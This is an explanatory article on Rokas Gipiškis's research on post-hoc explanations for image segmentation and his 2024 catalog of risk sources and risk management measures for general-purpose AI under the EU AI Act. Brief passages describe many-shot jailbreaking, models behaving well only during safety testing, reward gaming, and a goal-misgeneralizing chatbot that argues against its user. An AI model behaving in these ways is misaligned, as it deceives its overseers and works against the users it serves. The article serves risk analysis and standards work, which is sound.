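# Rokas Gipiškis on risk sources and risk management for general-purpose AI

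## Gipiškis's career and his research on explaining image segmentation

Rokas Gipiškis is a computer scientist at Vilnius University in Lithuania and a researcher at the AI Standards Lab, a nonprofit that drafts material for AI safety standards. He is best known as the first-listed author of a 2024 catalog of risk sources and risk management measures for general-purpose AI. He and his co-authors wrote it so that standards committees could copy from it.

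According to his doctoral dissertation, *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (2025), Gipiškis earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy, with a minor in computer science, at Vytautas Magnus University in 2018 and a master's in computer science at Vilnius University in 2020. He did his doctoral work at Vilnius from 2020 to 2024 under Olga Kurasova, a professor of informatics. His progress slides on neural networks for brain images, *Konvoliuciniai neuroniniai tinklai galvos smegenų vaizdams segmentuoti*, list visits during those years of three months at the University of Milan, five at Naples, four at Padua and five at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan. When he made the slides, he was two months into a stay at National Taiwan University. Vilnius University's public notice, *Defence of Dissertation* (2025), set his defense for June 26, 2025. His staff page at the university,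 *Dr. Rokas Gipiškis*, lists him as a researcher in the Cognitive Computing Group, and the title "Dr." implies that he passed the defense.

His doctoral research is in explainable AI, the field that tries to show why a model produced a given output. A radiologist can learn from an accuracy score how often a network is right on test images, but not what the network relied on in a particular image. Gipiškis worked on post-hoc methods, which explain a trained network without retraining it.

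### Explaining many pixels at once

An image classifier assigns one label, such as "dog", to a whole picture. A common way to explain that label is a saliency map, an image that shows which pixels most influenced the output. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a 640 by 480 photograph yields 307,200 labels, each of which could have its own saliency map. That is too many for anyone to read, and making a single map instead requires choosing which pixels it should explain and how to combine them.

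It is also unclear what a good map would look like. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*, ask whether it should cover the whole object or only the boundary, and whether the most influential pixels can lie outside the object. Sometimes they do, as in the survey's example of a network that detected sky mainly because of the trees next to it. There is no ground truth to check such a map against, and in medical images even experts draw the boundaries differently.

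The dissertation's solution to the first problem, the choice of pixels, is to add up scores. For each pixel *p* the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class *c*, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Call that score g(c, p), and let *A* be the set of pixels that one wants explained. Then

g(c, A) = Σ g(c, p), summed over all pixels p in A

G(c, A) = ∂g(c, A) / ∂x

where *x* is the input image. The first line reduces many predictions to a single number. The second gives the saliency map: for every pixel of the input, how much that number would change if the pixel changed a little.

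In a row of three gray pixels with brightness x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network's score for "boat" might be 2x₁ + x₂ at the first pixel and 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the second. If *A* holds these two pixels, the sum is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ and the saliency map is (2, 3, 3). The third pixel counts as much as the second even though it lies outside *A*, just as the trees counted for the sky. If *A* holds only the first pixel, the map is (2, 1, 0). The choice of *A* changes the explanation even though the network and the image stay the same. Adding the scores can also hide a pixel's influence. If the first score also included −3x₃, the third entry would be zero, although both predictions would depend on that pixel.

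### Three methods carried over from classification

Gipiškis adapted three existing techniques. The simplest is occlusion, which covers a small square of the image, runs the network again, records how much worse the result is, and moves the square along until it has covered the whole image. He measured the drop in quality with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted region and the true one, divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Summed logits can be used instead of the Dice coefficient.

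Ablation-CAM works inside a convolutional network, which runs many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the filter responded. The method sets one feature map at a time to zero, runs the rest of the network, and compares the summed logits for a class with their original sum. In Gipiškis's version, the sum covers only the pixels that the network had assigned to that class. Each map's weight is the drop in the sum divided by the original sum, so if the sum falls from 200 to 150, the weight is 0.25. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps.

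The gradient method applies the formula above directly. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so he also tried SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used three sets of images. COCO is a public collection of everyday photographs, with 21 classes in the version Gipiškis used. CTI FoodTech, a maker of fruit-processing machines, supplied 752 images of peaches, in which the network had to find the cutting line. The third set, from Graz University of Technology, has 400 aerial drone images in 20 categories. For the peaches and the drone images, Gipiškis trained separate U-Nets, standard segmentation networks that compress an image and then expand it again. Their mean Dice coefficients were 0.778 on the peaches and 0.693 on the drone images. Both models were therefore fairly imperfect, but that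 is not in itself a drawback for explaining them, since he considers such maps most useful where the segmentation is wrong.

He ran the occlusion tests on COCO with two pretrained networks, FCN and DeepLabV3. Covering part of an object usually just removed that part from the segmented region. The Dice scores changed very little, often only in the third decimal place, and a map drawn from them looked flat. Rescaling the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 raised their standard deviation by two to three orders of magnitude and made the maps readable. But a rescaled map no longer shows how small the original changes were, so vivid colors don't necessarily mean a large effect. Maps built on summed logits were more sensitive, and he thinks they may be the better choice.

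The color of the square mattered too. On a light background, the networks could label a black square as part of the object. To compare colors, Gipiškis used deletion curves, which plot how fast the class score falls as the pixels that a map ranks highest are removed step by step. A steep fall suggests that the map found pixels the network depended on. With squares of 50 by 50 pixels, gray did better than black or white, and black did worst in most cases. With black squares of 10 by 10, the score for an airplane reached zero once 20 to 30 percent of the pixels had been removed. He concludes that colors close to those in the image work best. But the curves come from only two photographs, one of an airplane and one of a dog, which is weak support for a general rule. A half-covered photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, which may account for some of the fall.

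Gipiškis compared Ablation-CAM with gradient maps by eye. On the peaches, gradient maps marked the right area and a wide band around it, while Ablation-CAM stayed close to the pit. For one badly segmented peach, the heatmap showed the oval of the pit but nothing along the suture line, the groove that the network had failed to trace. Gipiškis also switched off only parts of feature maps, and found that removing the region of the cutting line changed the output more than removing the background. This agrees with earlier work on classifiers, though the test used 50 random rounds on a single image.

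Clearer maps cost more computation. The counts below come from the settings that Gipiškis used.

| Method | Work needed for one map | Look of the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | noisy |
| SmoothGrad | 50 gradient calculations | less noisy |
| Ablation-CAM | 256 forward passes (U-Net) or 1,024 (FCN) | clearer, more concentrated |
| Occlusion | 294 forward passes with 30 × 30 squares, 2,752 with 10 × 10 | more detail with small squares, sometimes noisy |

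He recommends gradient-based methods when a machine must react immediately, as on a fruit-pitting line, and slower methods when there is time to wait, as when reviewing the previous day's failures.

### Explanations that someone has tampered with

Gipiškis also found that saliency maps do not stay reliable when someone deliberately alters the image. Small changes to the input can replace the saliency map with one chosen in advance while leaving the segmentation almost unchanged. He and four co-authors published the result in 2023, extending to segmentation what other researchers had shown for classifiers. In a 2024 summary of his doctoral project, *XAI-driven Model Improvements in Interpretable Image Segmentation*, he writes that the explanation "is arbitrarily manipulated".

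The word "arbitrarily" somewhat overstates the evidence, which consists of chosen targets on the peach and drone images. Some attempts left visible distortions. The attacker in these tests also had access to the network's internals, and Gipiškis leaves to later research whether the attack also works on models that an outsider can only query.

Even so, the result means that a sensible-looking saliency map is not enough reason to trust a segmentation, because someone could have changed the image first. To rely on the map, an operator has to know where the image came from. The finding is no objection to using saliency maps to study why a network misread an ordinary peach when no adversary is involved. The maps may even help with defense, since attacks that change the segmentation itself also change the map, and Gipiškis suggests that these changes could help to detect such attacks.

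In their survey, Gipiškis and colleagues review earlier criticism of saliency maps. In studies of classifiers, some saliency methods behaved like edge detectors, producing much the same picture whatever the model had learned. Simple gradients passed some of the tests in those studies. Gipiškis and colleagues knew of no study that had repeated these tests for segmentation.

### The survey and its medical cases

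The same survey, which its authors call the first comprehensive one on the subject, sorts methods by how they produce an explanation:

- Prototype-based methods compare parts of the image with typical examples from the training data.
- Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the image that would change the output.
- Perturbation-based methods cover parts of the input, or switch off feature maps, and measure the effect.
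- Gradient-based methods differentiate the output with respect to the input or to a layer inside the network.
- Architecture-based methods build the network differently so that people can follow its workings.

The categories overlap. Gipiškis concedes that most prototype methods could equally count as architecture-based, since they add a special layer to the network. He keeps the two categories separate because they are separate in the literature on classification.

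Most of the applications are in medicine. A table in the dissertation lists 33 medical studies from 2018 to 2024, 11 of them in oncology, with others on polyps, retinal layers, heart chambers and skin lesions. One study of the pancreas trained a second, smaller network to find which parts of a CT scan could be covered with noise without harming the segmentation, and treated the remaining parts as important. In another, on head and neck tumors, two kinds of heatmap seemed to be based on the same features that pathologists use. Only 7 of the 33 studies evaluated their explanations quantitatively. The rest showed images for readers to judge, which makes it hard to say whether any method is better than another.

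Gipiškis's first work on image segmentation was medical. For a 2021 poster, *Application of CNNs for Brain MRI Image Segmentation*, he and Kurasova used MRI scans of 110 patients with brain tumors, collected at five medical centers, to compare three networks that outline abnormal tissue. The poster gives Dice coefficients of 0.870 for U-Net, 0.877 for a variant called Attention U-Net and 0.800 for SegNet. It describes testing all three, but credits the first two, unlike SegNet, to other people's public code, so it is unclear whether Gipiškis and Kurasova measured those two scores themselves. The 0.007 gap between the two is also too small to support a firm conclusion about which network is better.

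The results with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that uses a network's last convolutional layer to highlight image regions, are more telling for his later work. For networks trained on non-medical images, it gave no explanations that Gipiškis and Kurasova could relate to diagnostic criteria. They proposed the method as an extra way for experts to check whether a good Dice score coincides with attention to the right tissue.

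### Where the field stands in 2026

Two papers from 2026 that cite this research take up problems it left open. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation that perturbation requires. Their method hides many different combinations of regions in a CT scan and estimates from the results what each region contributes. Fine-grained maps took 2,000 combinations per explanation. Storing results for the parts of the scan that a combination leaves untouched saved 15 to 30 percent of the computation, but the method still needs far more than a single gradient does. The choice of regions also involved a new trade-off, because regular blocks often scored best on tests of faithfulness to the network, while regions that follow the organs were easier for clinicians to interpret. Brioso, Sichili and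 colleagues consider explanation for segmentation still "substantially less consolidated" than for classification.

*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) crosses the survey's categories by making prototype explanations post-hoc. Earlier prototype networks had to be trained from scratch and lost accuracy. On a standard benchmark, two of them scored about 72 percent, compared with 77.69 percent for the ordinary network. These scores are mean intersection over union, which is the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. PiPS rotates the coordinates of a trained network's internal features and rotates the final layer to match, so the output stays the same. It then pairs each part of an object with similar patches from the training images. Its accuracy was 85.70 percent, the same as the unmodified network's.

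However, that figure follows from how the method is constructed, and any method that leaves the output unchanged, including simple gradients, would share it. It shows that the explanation does not reduce accuracy, but not that the explanation is correct. Adamczyk and colleagues cite Gipiškis's dissertation as an example of post-hoc work on segmentation, which had so far offered attribution maps and attacks. They argue that such maps lack the "looks like this" reasoning that people find easy to follow.

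### The AI Standards Lab and the terms of EU law

By 2024 Gipiškis was also publishing on the risks of general-purpose AI, with people from the AI Standards Lab. The Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot project led by Koen Holtman at the AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on AI safety in teams. Gil, an engineer who co-authored the 2024 catalog with Gipiškis and Holtman, describes himself as a co-founder of the Lab and puts its funding at more than $1 million. Part of that was a $200,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that published the grant.

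The Lab's members read the research literature on AI safety and rewrite it in the language of standards, using an internal style guide to keep the wording consistent. They planned to produce checklists of risk sources, harms and risk management measures. Their premise is that much of the needed knowledge is already in papers that a standards committee has no time to search.

The law behind this work is the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, part of which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). A GPAI model, such as a large language model, can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. A GPAI system is a product that contains at least one such model, for example a chatbot. The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties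 because of systemic risk. In the Act, this means a risk from those models that can affect society at large and spread across the value chain, from the original developer to the businesses that build on its model.

The Act states these duties broadly, and the detail would normally come from technical standards, which are documents where a recognized body sets out agreed requirements or methods. Schiff (2026) notes in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that regulators increasingly delegate governance to such bodies. In Europe, two standardization organizations, CEN and CENELEC, jointly develop the AI standards. Their process can take years, and the think tank interface points out that this was far too long for GPAI rules that took effect on August 2, 2025.

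The EU therefore filled the gap with a code of practice, a voluntary document that GPAI providers can use to show they comply with the Act. It was published in July 2025 and is meant to ease compliance while outside bodies write the standards, according to the European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025). Muller and Teilhard De Chardin explain in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the parts on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while the third part, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by Stelling, Yang and colleagues including Gipiškis, compared a draft of the safety and security part with what AI companies were already doing.

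## The catalog's definitions and contents

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogs sources of GPAI risk and existing methods for managing them. It appeared in October 2024, nine months before the final code of practice. Each of its 192 entries has a label, either "risk source" or "risk management measure", followed by a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook.

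### Four definitions

The authors chose terms that would fit the AI Act, though only one of their four central definitions comes from the Act itself.

| Term | Meaning in the catalog | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | the probability that a harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm | EU AI Act |
| Harm | a negative event or negative social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard |
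| Risk source | something that could create risk, either by itself or in combination with other things | ISO 31000, an international standard |
| Risk management measure | a measure designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with other measures | no source cited |

One of the catalog's examples, a stop sign with a sticker on it, illustrates its terms. The sticker is a risk source because it can make a self-driving car misread the sign. A crash would be the harm, and a risk source always comes before the harm in the chain of causes. The risk is the probability of such a crash combined with its severity. Training the car's network on altered signs is a risk management measure.

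Harm includes social developments as well as single events, so a slow loss of trust in public institutions would count. The authors consider the definition broad enough to cover every systemic risk that the Act's GPAI rules address.

The paper defines a measure by its purpose. On their poster for *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, the same authors define it by its effect, as something that reduces risk when people apply it in its proper context. Under the poster's definition, a safeguard that turned out not to work would not count as a measure. The paper's definition suits a catalog better because nobody yet knows how well some of the entries work. It also covers methods that only identify a risk, such as a test that reveals a dangerous ability without removing it.

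Some international standards use "hazard" for essentially what the catalog calls a risk source, and Gipiškis and his coauthors have no strong opinion on which word is better. The word "risk" causes more confusion. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. By March 2026, the repository's database at MIT held 1,725 such risks from 74 documents. Its categories include competition between developers, which the catalog treats as a risk source, and environmental harm, which the catalog's definitions make a harm. One of the documents is a 2022 taxonomy of risk sources by Steimers and Schneider, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) presents under the question "What are the risks from AI?"

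Gipiškis and colleagues note that their risk sources correspond to what risk databases list as risks. The catalog uses "risk" to mean something a company estimates for a particular product, so no general list could contain risks in this sense.

### Entries that play two roles

The labels describe what something does in a given situation, so one technique can be both a risk management measure and a source of risk. The authors acknowledge this and usually handle it by adding a second entry.

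Adversarial training is a measure in which developers generate inputs that fool a model and then train it to answer them correctly. The next entry is a risk source, robust overfitting, in which a model trained this way for too long becomes less robust on new data. Developers therefore have to keep testing the model on new data during training.

A robustness certificate can help an attacker even when it works as promised. The certificate is a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer:

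f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r

Here *x* is an image, f(x) is the label the model gives it, and ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose an image has two pixels and *r* is 0.5. Changing both pixels by 0.3 gives a size of 0.42, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same. Changing both by 0.4 gives 0.57, and the guarantee no longer applies. An attacker who knows *r* can skip changes smaller than *r* and search just above it.

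Benchmarking, which compares models on a standard set of questions or tasks, is also a measure. It becomes unreliable when the test material gets into the training data, and the catalog has six entries on how this can happen. Interpretability can likewise reduce risk or create it. Developers can use it to look for deception inside a model, but someone who finds the neurons that encode safety-related features could also weaken them. The catalog's risk sources include two problems that also appear in Gipiškis's doctoral research: manipulated explanations and heatmaps that merely trace edges.

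In a few places the labels don't fit the definitions. "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is labeled a measure, but its description says that one developer's unrestricted release can undo the precautions of the others. That is a risk source, so the label is probably a mistake. "Damage to critical infrastructure" is labeled a risk source, although damage to property is a harm under the authors' definition. Its description does concern a risk source, the failure of AI systems inside transport or power networks.

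### The seven parts

A count of the entries by label shows how unevenly the material falls across the catalog.

| Part | Risk sources | Measures | Of these, "Experimental" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model development | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Impacts | 38 | 9 | 1 |
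| Total | 109 | 83 | 15 |

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, also extracted 83 measures from the paper.

The part on development covers training data, training, and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an already trained model to a task. One risk source is that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. For example, a business that fine-tunes a chatbot for its customers may unintentionally make harmful answers more likely. The measures include data cleaning, which can start with a simple check for duplicate files and go on to statistical methods that flag the most influential training samples.

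Evaluation includes benchmarks, audits and red teaming, in which people simulate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. The authors warn that auditors may have a conflict of interest if they are too close to the developer. The corresponding measure is to give early access to outside auditors whom the provider did not select.

The part on attacks and failure modes is mostly about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to bypass its safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers. A few examples might have no effect, but a large number makes a harmful reply more likely. Adversarial training, red teaming and the filtering of inputs and outputs appear in other parts of the catalog, so the zero in the table does not mean that developers have no defenses.

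The entries on agency cover systems that pursue an objective by acting on their environment. In the catalog's example of goal misgeneralization, a scheduling chatbot works for a user who always meets people in restaurants. When the user asks for online meetings because of the pandemic, the chatbot argues that the restaurant is safe. It still schedules and persuades well, but it has learned the wrong goal.

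The catalog's deployment part consists almost entirely of risk management measures, many of them risk assessment techniques from other industries. One is bow-tie analysis, in which a team writes the unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes and the preventive controls on the left, and its effects and the controls that limit damage on the right. If the event is a model explaining how to make a bioweapon, filtering the training data belongs on the left and filtering the model's output on the right. The only risk source in this part is that a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, after releasing them.

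One of the cybersecurity measures limits the speed of a data center's outside connections. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which leaves time to notice a theft. The cybersecurity section is short, at least partly because the authors mostly left out measures already covered by ISO standards, including two on information security.

The impacts range from deepfakes to energy use. In finance, many firms using similar models may react to a market signal in the same way at once and cause a crash. Redundancy is one of the few measures for physical impacts. For example, an aircraft whose landing gear depends on AI also needs a mechanical or hydraulic way to lower it.

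On their poster, Gipiškis and colleagues report a general lack of measures for the risks in evaluating models. This may be true even though evaluation has more measures than any other part of the catalog, because many of those measures are ways of testing a model or rules for maintaining benchmarks. When a model's output is too difficult for people to judge, the catalog's main suggestions are to have another AI model evaluate it or to have two models debate it, both of which are labeled "Experimental".

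That label matters because safety laws typically require companies to take the state of the art into account. The European Commission describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is accepted as good practice, and says it need not include experimental research. The authors believe that knowledge of all the listed risk sources is part of the state of the art. They do not extend this to the 15 experimental measures, which often show an effect in studies but have poorly understood drawbacks. On this view, a company can be at fault for overlooking a danger that nobody has a mature way to handle. This problem is clearest in the section on agency, where three of the five measures are experimental.

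### The safety-engineering loop

The authors place their entries in a loop that runs from a trained model to a decision on whether to release it. The provider's safety team looks for risk sources and evaluates the risks. It then chooses measures, which may include changing the model, and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The process continues after release, when monitoring can reveal new problems.

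The risk sources serve as a checklist for the initial search. No team can be certain that it has overlooked nothing, but going through a list lowers the chance of an omission. The authors recommend using the checklist alongside other tools, such as hiring specialists who know the literature and past incidents. The measures serve as a menu for the later steps.

### A leaked benchmark, from source to harm

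Benchmark leakage shows how an entry that looks like a technicality can end in an injury. Suppose that a company wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about drug interactions, and that it requires a benchmark score of at least 85 percent. On questions it has never seen, the model gets 80 percent right. However, 400 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and the model has memorized the answers. With *ℓ* for the leaked share and *a* for the accuracy on new questions, the score is

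S = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × a = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

The model passes, and the company releases it. Users get a wrong answer to one new question in five, although the score suggested about one in eight. Eventually someone takes two drugs that should not be combined and ends up in the hospital.

The leak raised the risk only because the company based its release decision on the score. It did not make the model worse at answering new questions. The words "in combination" in the definition of a risk source cover such cases.

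The catalog has measures for every link of this chain. Before training, the people who write a benchmark can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can find and remove them. Before relying on the score, the company can compare the training data with the benchmark and publish the overlap. Anyone can then correct the result:

a = (S − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ) = (0.88 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.8

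The corrected figure is below the required 85 percent. The correction assumes that the model answered every leaked question correctly and that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. A search for identical text would also miss a benchmark translated into another language, which the catalog lists separately. A benchmark with newly written questions avoids both problems.

If the company still makes the wrong decision, a gradual release exposes fewer people to the errors. Pop-up messages can direct users to a reliable source on sensitive topics, and businesses that build on the model can report serious faults to the provider. The leak can still recur, because users may type benchmark questions into the chatbot. If the company trains the next version on those conversations, the next score will be too high as well.

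### Priorities and acceptable risk

The catalog does not rank its entries. High energy consumption and an AI system that copies itself to other computers appear in the same format, and the authors leave each company or regulator to judge which matters more in its situation.

They do describe a tool for ranking, the risk matrix, which typically scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. In their example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1 percent and 5 means a chance above 90 percent. A severity of 1 means a mild inconvenience, and 5 begins at one death or more than $10 million in damage. On this scale, an almost certain mild inconvenience and a very unlikely death both score 5. A disaster that kills thousands gets the same severity score as one that kills a single person. The scale is only an illustration, but any such matrix depends on someone's judgment about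 how to compare different harms.

The authors say that deciding what level of risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step for GPAI, because it takes moral as well as technical judgment. They argue that under the AI Act, the safety team and its managers should not make the moral judgment alone but need to find out what society as a whole accepts. In mature industries, deciding the acceptable level can be as easy as looking up a threshold in a standard. No such threshold exists for the newest models, and the authors do not take the question further.

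Other lists have similar gaps. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks they listed are, and Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate whether the measures they collected work or what they cost. Saeri and colleagues credit the catalog with proposing to link measures to risk sources, which many lists fail to do. In practice the link is loose, since it often consists of two entries listed near each other.

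### The authors' views on managing risk

Gipiškis and colleagues think some of the greatest challenges in risk assessment come from false negatives, where a provider wrongly concludes that it has dealt with a risk. Red teaming and benchmarks are necessary, but a model that passes them may still be unsafe. The tests may have been too narrow, or someone may have trained the model to behave well only during safety training.

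Commercial pressure makes such mistakes more likely. A red-teaming exercise can take outside experts hundreds of hours, and their findings can delay a launch, so providers are tempted to move staff from safety to product work. At worst, this leads to "safetywashing", where a company cares more about looking safe than about managing risk. The catalog cites a statistical analysis in which high scores on safety benchmarks correlated with general performance, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

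Providers also have to make decisions before anyone knows where the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should lie. The authors advise them to react quickly to new risks while keeping rigorous internal practices. They also recommend a procedure for deciding whether to stop a deployment when a model fails a fundamental risk assessment, even if stopping conflicts with the provider's other interests.

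They want more flexibility for small companies. If a model poses no systemic risk, hiring outside experts may cost more than the small reduction in risk is worth. They suggest a public institution could offer free safety tests. They also want regulation to allow different approaches, such as tightly controlling who uses a model, or releasing it openly but restricting its dangerous capabilities. The second approach is harder to defend on the catalog's own evidence, because bad actors can cheaply fine-tune an open model for harmful purposes and the technical safeguards the catalog lists against this are all experimental.

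A long checklist can itself produce false negatives. A team that has ticked off 109 risk sources may feel finished even though the one that matters is missing from the list, or got as little attention as the rest. The authors say that the catalog is only a starting point and that nobody should assume a list derived from it is complete. This is a fair answer for people who read the whole paper, but the authors also invite standards writers to copy individual entries, and the warning can easily be left out when they do. A fixed ranking would not solve the problem either, since the importance of a risk depends on the model and its use.

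*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) raises a different objection, directed at the taxonomy of Saeri and colleagues, which used the catalog as one of its 13 sources. The paper argues that a list of measures has a firmer basis if it draws on what organizations did in real AI incidents than if it relies on published frameworks alone. The criticism also largely applies to the catalog, which draws mainly on the literature, although a few entries cite real cases, such as an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. But a list based only on past incidents would leave out dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

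### What has changed since 2024

Some entries describe what AI could do in 2024 and are now out of date. The authors wrote that systems at the time gave malicious actors no significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but showed "early signs" of doing so. A standard that copied that sentence in 2026 would be using a judgment about models that are several generations old.

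The authors also found measures for autonomous systems lacking. They advised providers to discourage or even forbid customers from building highly autonomous systems on their models. Companies have nonetheless adopted more general-purpose AI agents. Saeri and colleagues cite a KPMG survey in which adoption rose from 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 33 percent in the second.

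## The proposed taxonomies of harms and risk sources

Gipiškis and colleagues grouped the catalog's entries by theme into seven parts to help readers find them. The parts don't form a taxonomy, and the paper acknowledges that some entries belong in several. Readers are left free to choose their own taxonomy, and an appendix offers two as examples, one of harms and one of the dimensions along which risk sources differ.

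Many taxonomies of AI risk already existed, but Gipiškis and colleagues proposed new ones because they thought the MIT AI Risk Repository did not cleanly separate causes from effects. The repository has a Causal Taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI causes a risk, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs, and a Domain Taxonomy of seven subject areas, such as misinformation. One of these areas is "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and a failure is usually a cause of harm rather than a harm. The criticism is fair, because Slattery and colleagues, who created the repository, describe the domains as covering both hazards and harms. They also include AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which may never hurt anyone. A company that mixes causes with harms can count one problem twice, or record a weakness without asking whom it could harm.

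### The taxonomy of harms

The authors distinguish direct harms, which result from what an AI system outputs or does, from negative externalities, which come mostly from the resources that AI uses. They put direct harms in four groups:

- System and operational harms arise where AI works inside other systems, so that one failure can spread. The entries include cyberattacks, financial markets, critical infrastructure, transport and autonomous weapons.
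- Content safety harms come from output that is harmful in itself, such as hate speech, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, or information about chemical and biological weapons.
- Societal harms are less direct but affect larger parts of society. They include political usage, economic harm, deception such as fraud, and manipulation such as deepfakes.
- Legal and rights-related harms cover discrimination, loss of privacy and criminal activities.

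The externalities include the effects of manufacturing hardware, which can damage the environment and exploit workers, and the energy needed to run it. They also include inequality, because whoever develops the best AI gains disproportionate power. Such imbalances could lead to conflict between countries.

Several of these entries do not meet the paper's own definition of harm, which requires damage or loss, and the paper does not discuss this. "Political usage" is the clearest case, since a party can use a chatbot to translate its leaflets without harming anyone. "Critical infrastructure" is a place where harm could happen, and a "potential for conflict" is closer to a risk. Fraud qualifies because the victim loses money.

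Manipulation is harder to classify as either a risk source or a harm. If a deepfake changes how people vote, the manipulation looks like a risk source, and the harm is the distorted election. But someone can also regard being manipulated as a harm in itself. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025), who also co-authored the catalog, counts loss of autonomy as a harm.

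The taxonomy of harms therefore has some of the same mixing that its authors criticized in the repository. They adopted most of the direct categories from two earlier lists of AI risks, which may explain the mixing. A company that uses the taxonomy can correct for this by writing down who would lose what for each entry.

### Five dimensions of risk sources

For risk sources, the authors propose five dimensions and attach measures to each.

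| Dimension | Values | Measures the authors suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | intentional, unintentional, partially intentional | evaluations, red teaming, guardrails and gradual release; for misuse, usage policies and checks on customers' identity |
| Entity | human, AI, combination of the two | an appropriate level of human oversight |
| Failure dynamics | isolated failure, system failure | monitoring for unexpected risks |
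| Technical attributes | capability, inadequacy | better training data, fine-tuning against harmful behavior |
| Stage of emergence | pre-deployment, post-deployment | risk assessment before deployment, then monitoring, updates or recalls |

Technical attributes have further subdivisions. A capability is inherent if the model itself has it, whether or not anyone trained it deliberately, and extrinsic if it depends on outside tools. More training data and computing power increase the risks from inherent capabilities, while better and more connected tools increase the risks from extrinsic ones. The authors suggest no measures specifically for capabilities. The two measures in the table come from their discussion of inadequacy.

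They divide inadequacy by how a model learned. A model that learned from a fixed set of data may be inaccurate, unreliable or easily thrown off by unusual inputs, or its data may have been biased. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the reward may encourage unwanted behavior, or the model may find a way to score well without doing the task. Developers usually train large language models in both ways, so a single model can have both kinds of problem.

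The values within each dimension are meant to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Every risk source should then have exactly one value per dimension, but the paper's own examples show that this is difficult to achieve.

One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock market collapse that resulted partly from interactions between trading algorithms that were each working as intended. Gipiškis and colleagues call this a system failure, following Normal Accident Theory, which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail without any broken part or careless operator. Checking each algorithm separately would have revealed nothing to repair, so they suggest monitoring. The crash fits this dimension well, but it is unclear whether it counts as intentional, since the traders meant to trade but not to crash the market. It would be intentional for Gipiškis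 and colleagues, who write of intentional or unintentional actions, but unintentional for Slattery and colleagues, who classify intent by whether the outcome was expected.

The authors admit that the line between capability and inadequacy can blur. A model that writes falsehoods can be good at fiction or bad at telling the truth. The same false paragraph about a drug could be what a novelist asked for and a dangerous error for a patient. In Chin's later wording, a model either succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. On that reading, examining the model alone cannot show whether a behavior is a capability or an inadequacy, because that depends on what someone wanted from the model. The distinction matters in practice because a developer might respond to a capability by restricting access and to an inadequacy by improving accuracy.

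The values also do not cover every case. An auditor who is too close to the developer is one of the catalog's own risk sources, but is neither a capability nor an inadequacy of an AI system. A leaked benchmark can enter the training data before release and again afterwards through users' conversations, and there is no value for both stages. Slattery and colleagues have an "Other" value for such cases and for vague descriptions. They used it for 20 percent of risks when coding entity, 25 percent for timing and 30 percent for intent. Some of those risks might have fitted another value if the original documents had been clearer.

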